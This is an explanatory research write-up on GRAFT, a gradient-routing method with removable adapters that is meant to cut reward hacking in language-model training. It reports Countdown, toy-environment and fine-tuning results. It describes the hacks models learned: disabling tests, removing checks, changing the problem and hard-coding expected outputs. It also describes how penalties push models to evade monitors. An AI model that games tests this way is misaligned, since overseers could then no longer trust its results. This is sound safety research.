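GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small networks, called adapters, to the MLP block in every layer. After training, the developer keeps one adapter and deletes the other. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 28 million parameters. Both start with no effect on the model's output.

| Training answer | Adapters switched on | Kept adapter | Removable adapter |
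|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Updated | Updated |
| Flagged | Both | Not updated | Updated, with gradient doubled |
| Anchor training | Kept adapter only | Updated | Not updated |

A flagged answer receives its full reward but, as in SGTM, does not update the parameters the developer keeps. Any advantage over filtering comes from the removable adapter, which affects both the answers the model writes and the gradients from unflagged answers.

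Adding this to GRPO requires a change to the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of unflagged rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

If flagged hacks counted towards the group's mean reward, the negative advantages would outweigh the positive ones, as in the earlier four-answer example, and the kept adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. Ward and colleagues found that this made the adapter unstable when used alone. Their formula makes the advantages of the unflagged answers in each group add up to zero.

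With this formula, the kept adapter can still get no training signal from a prompt. If every unflagged answer fails, their advantages are all zero. A single honest solution among 15 flagged hacks also gets an advantage of zero, because it is compared only with itself.

Doubling the gradient for flagged answers keeps the monitor from acting as a reward. A flagged answer updates one adapter instead of two, so without the doubling it would change the model about half as much as an unflagged answer. The model would then learn the hacks that the monitor misses faster than the ones it catches.

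Adam's rescaling would cancel most of this effect. If nearly all of the removable adapter's gradient comes from flagged answers, doubling that gradient also doubles Adam's estimate of its size, so the step stays the same. In the kept adapter, Adam would enlarge whatever gradient remained after masking. GRAFT instead estimates the size from the gradient each adapter would have received without routing.

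Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA in place of the MLP adapters, but it separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were unrestricted matrices, every unflagged answer would give both the same gradient, so both would learn the same things from it. LoRA's low rank weakens this effect but does not remove it. The MLP adapters have separate hidden units, so their gradients can differ.

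Anchor training prepares the kept adapter to work alone, as it will in deployment. For a small share of answers, GRAFT switches off the removable adapter and updates only the kept one. These answers ideally come from an environment without a loophole, because rewarding a hack here would reinforce it in the model that the developer plans to deploy.

### The Countdown test

Ward and colleagues ran their main experiment in the environment from *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns full reward if its solution passes the edited test. It can cheat by making the test accept anything, by removing the check that it used each number exactly once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor flags every test that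 accepts anything but never flags the other two hacks.

The model, Qwen3-8B, first went through supervised fine-tuning on examples, about 1.2% of which were hacks. This gave it a starting hack rate of 4.7%, including 2.0 percentage points from hacks the monitor could detect. In *Countdown-Code*'s experiments, Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack without this fine-tuning. A developer who could remove the hacks from the fine-tuning examples might therefore not need GRAFT here, but the environment makes it possible to measure hidden hacking exactly.

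With no intervention, reinforcement learning taught the model to hack in most of its answers, and performance collapsed in two of three runs. A penalty eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect, but the model then removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer using the reward and the monitor to choose between the baseline models would have picked a penalised model that hacked 28% of the time.

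After the removable adapter was deleted, the GRAFT model hacked in 1.6% of its answers. In a version of the task without the loophole, it solved 79.2% of problems, compared with 60.2% before reinforcement learning. This is a gain of 19 points, though the paper's text gives roughly 16. Before deletion, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its answers, while the hidden kinds of hack never became common.

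Deleting new parameters can reduce hacking even when the routing has little to do with it. In *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, the July 2026 experiment with a meaningless vampire direction, routing by a random direction still lowered hacking from 32% to 9% on 32 test prompts. To check for this effect, Ward and colleagues trained the same two adapters without routing, updated both on every answer, and deleted one. This model solved about as many problems as the GRAFT model but still hacked 22% of the time, so routing was needed to bring hacking close to zero. Training only on the anchor task, LeetCode problems without a loophole, taught no hacking but improved Countdown performance only slightly.

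The Countdown test had no filtering baseline during reinforcement learning. A filter would probably have let hidden hacks spread too, because they would have kept their full reward. At the start, about 2.4% of answers used one of the two kinds of hack that the monitor missed. If these answers were spread evenly over the prompts, about a third of groups of 16 would contain at least one. Only an experiment could show how far the hacks would spread, or whether the filtered model would solve more problems than the GRAFT model.

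GRAFT's advantage also depended on the environment. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. That method uses no monitor during training. It adds an instruction to hack to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. All the methods solved about the same share of problems in this variant, probably because the model could still learn the task from the prompts that did not allow hacking.

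The monitor also happened to detect the hack that the model used most. In *Countdown-Code*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with similar supervised training hacked almost entirely by disabling the test, but a 3-billion-parameter one that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. The same monitor would have flagged none of the smaller model's hacks, so GRAFT would have had no flagged rollouts to route.

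### Six toy environments with filtering

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with filtering in six toy environments, using SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model. The environments include the question-answering task with bonus words, as well as adding numbers, sorting a list and repeating a phrase. In each environment, hacking earns reward on only half of the prompts.

Models trained with filtering or a penalty still hacked often, almost always in ways the monitor missed. The GRAFT models used both detectable and hidden hacks before deletion, so they had not learned which kind was safe. After deletion, they had the lowest overall hack rate of any method and did better at the intended tasks than the original model, though penalised models often did even better.

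Here GRAFT did use some penalties. Ward and colleagues had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so they used the same environment and penalised flagged answers from the kept adapter. These made up a fifth of the answers in each step. The kept adapter was therefore exposed to the monitor's judgements, but much less than a model trained entirely with penalties.

In another set of runs, Ward and colleagues used the prompts that do not reward hacking as the anchor. GRAFT then eliminated hacking even when ordinary training answers outnumbered anchor answers 16 to one. Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the environments even when half the answers came from such prompts. But training on these prompts often restored much of the task performance by itself, so these runs are better evidence that GRAFT removes hacking than that it teaches the task.

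GRAFT also worked with monitors that missed some hacks at random in addition to their blind spots. Ward and colleagues lowered the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. At every level, GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did, though it often performed worse on the task. Even when the monitor flagged only 10% of detectable hacks, GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably.

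Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which penalties fail, so the results show what GRAFT can do in that situation, but not how often a developer would face it. A summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), describes it as limited to small models and simple monitors. None of the reinforcement learning experiments used a language model as a judge.

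### Learning from another model's hacks

GRAFT also works with supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples are fixed. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing programming tasks in a computer terminal. Half of the records contained reward hacking. They labelled a random fifth of the records with hacking and left all other records unlabelled, so about 44% of the unlabelled records contained hacking.

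They tested each model on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading, once with ordinary instructions and once with a prompt telling it to get around the grading. With that prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked about 30% of the time. The version of GRAFT without routing hacked about 80% of the time, so the labels mattered. The GRAFT model produced as many correct solutions as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

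With 99 tasks, a model with a true hack rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing no hacks. The difference from 30% is much too large to be explained by chance in which tasks were chosen, but each method had only one training run, so the difference could partly reflect luck in training.

Perfect filtering adds no examples of hacking, but it doesn't remove the original model's tendency to hack on request. It is less clear why GRAFT would remove that tendency. The kept adapter may have learned to counteract the removable one, though Ward and colleagues did not test this. When both adapters are on and the removable one makes hacking more likely, training on an honest example pushes the kept adapter away from hacking, and that change remains after the removable adapter is deleted. Removing the tendency is not necessarily desirable, since a model that refuses to look for flaws in a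 test when asked is failing to follow instructions.

Under ordinary instructions, all the methods, including GRAFT, hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, except ordinary training and a filter that removed only the labelled hacks. This is some evidence that routing handles missing labels better than filtering. But the version without routing also stayed below 5% and found more correct solutions than GRAFT, so deleting an adapter may have been enough here.

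### Why deletion removes hacks the monitor missed

Training on an undetected hack updates both adapters, so the kept adapter could learn the hack. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons it might not learn much.

The model may stop trying new hacks once it has learned one that works, an effect called preempting exploration. In the Countdown test, the model learned the detectable hack, which already earned full reward, and the hidden ones never spread. This explanation fits that experiment well, but it cannot explain the supervised results, where the model does not choose its training examples, or the toy environments where the model kept producing hidden hacks throughout training.

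This protection depends on hidden hacks staying rare, because GRAFT's formula still rewards the kept adapter strongly for each one. Suppose 16 answers include 12 with "actually", three plain ones and one with "indeed". The usual GRPO formula gives "indeed" an advantage of 0.48, because most of the other answers earn the same reward. GRAFT compares it only with the unflagged answers, which raises its advantage to 1.92.

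Another possible reason is inoculation, where hidden hacks produce smaller updates because the removable adapter has already made them likely. In a simple choice between using and not using a word, the update from a rewarded use is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. If the removable adapter raised the probability of "indeed" from 5% to 90%, each rewarded use would produce an update about a tenth as large. This requires the removable adapter to generalise from the flagged hacks it was trained on to the hidden ones.

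Some evidence suggests that hacking learned in a removable adapter can generalise to new tasks. Ward and colleagues gave the Countdown-trained model LeetCode problems in a similar two-file format. With both adapters on, 30.8% of the time it wrote the expected test answers directly into its code, a hack that was impossible in Countdown. The rate was 8.8% for the original model and 7.6% after the removable adapter was deleted. But the generalisation was fragile, since the removable adapter barely increased hacking in four of five other prompt formats.

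Inoculation with a fixed adapter does not fully explain the supervised results. Ward and colleagues trained an "inoculation adapter" on the labelled hacks, then froze it while a second adapter learned from the rest of the data. GRAFT did better, but their comparison included only the basic version of the inoculation method, not the versions with trained gates. *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that the basic version suppresses unwanted traits well but retains wanted ones less well than other methods, and that the gated versions largely fix this.

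The remaining explanation is absorption, in which a hidden hack mostly strengthens features already in the removable adapter. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this weak. In exploratory toy experiments, gradient lengths did not differ strongly between the two adapters, although they had differed strongly for the removable parameters in the bilingual model.

### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT cannot remove hidden hacks that have too little in common with the ones the monitor catches. In the toy addition task, which uses the same bonus words, the monitor originally caught answers containing "indeed". When Ward and colleagues reversed the monitor so that it missed those answers and caught the others, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. Similar reversals in two other environments did little harm. The researchers say this is because the monitor could still detect a substantial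 share of the hacks.

That share is hard to judge before training. The monitor could detect about 19% of the original model's hacks in the reversed addition task and about 20% in the question-answering task, where GRAFT succeeded. The outcome may depend on which hacks become common during training, which a developer cannot know in advance.

Deleting the removable adapter can also remove useful skills, since honest answers train both adapters. In the four prompt formats where hacking did not generalise, this lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. The loss of skills probably also contributes to GRAFT's weaker task performance in the toy environments. Anchor training is meant to limit the loss, but its importance varies. Without it, performance fell almost to zero in two toy environments and below the original model in a third. In the Countdown test, leaving it out made no significant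 difference, with 77.8% of problems solved and 0.4% hacking. Ward and colleagues suspect it would become necessary in longer training.

In the toy sorting task, the model should sort a list of numbers, but on half of the prompts it earns reward for copying the list unchanged. In the standard version, the other prompts include an instruction about the output format, which makes them easy to recognise. Ward and colleagues replaced that instruction with a subtler cue, putting the largest number first in the list. The model then tried to copy the list on every prompt, even where copying earned no extra reward, and never produced the sorted lists it needed to learn from.

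GRAFT cannot correct this, because it leaves the reward for copying in place. The removable adapter keeps producing copies, and the kept adapter has no successful sorting to learn from. A penalty did slightly better at teaching the task because it reduced the reward for copying on some prompts, which strengthened the incentive to try sorting. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. The penalties would encourage honest attempts, but would also reward the model for evading the monitors that set them.
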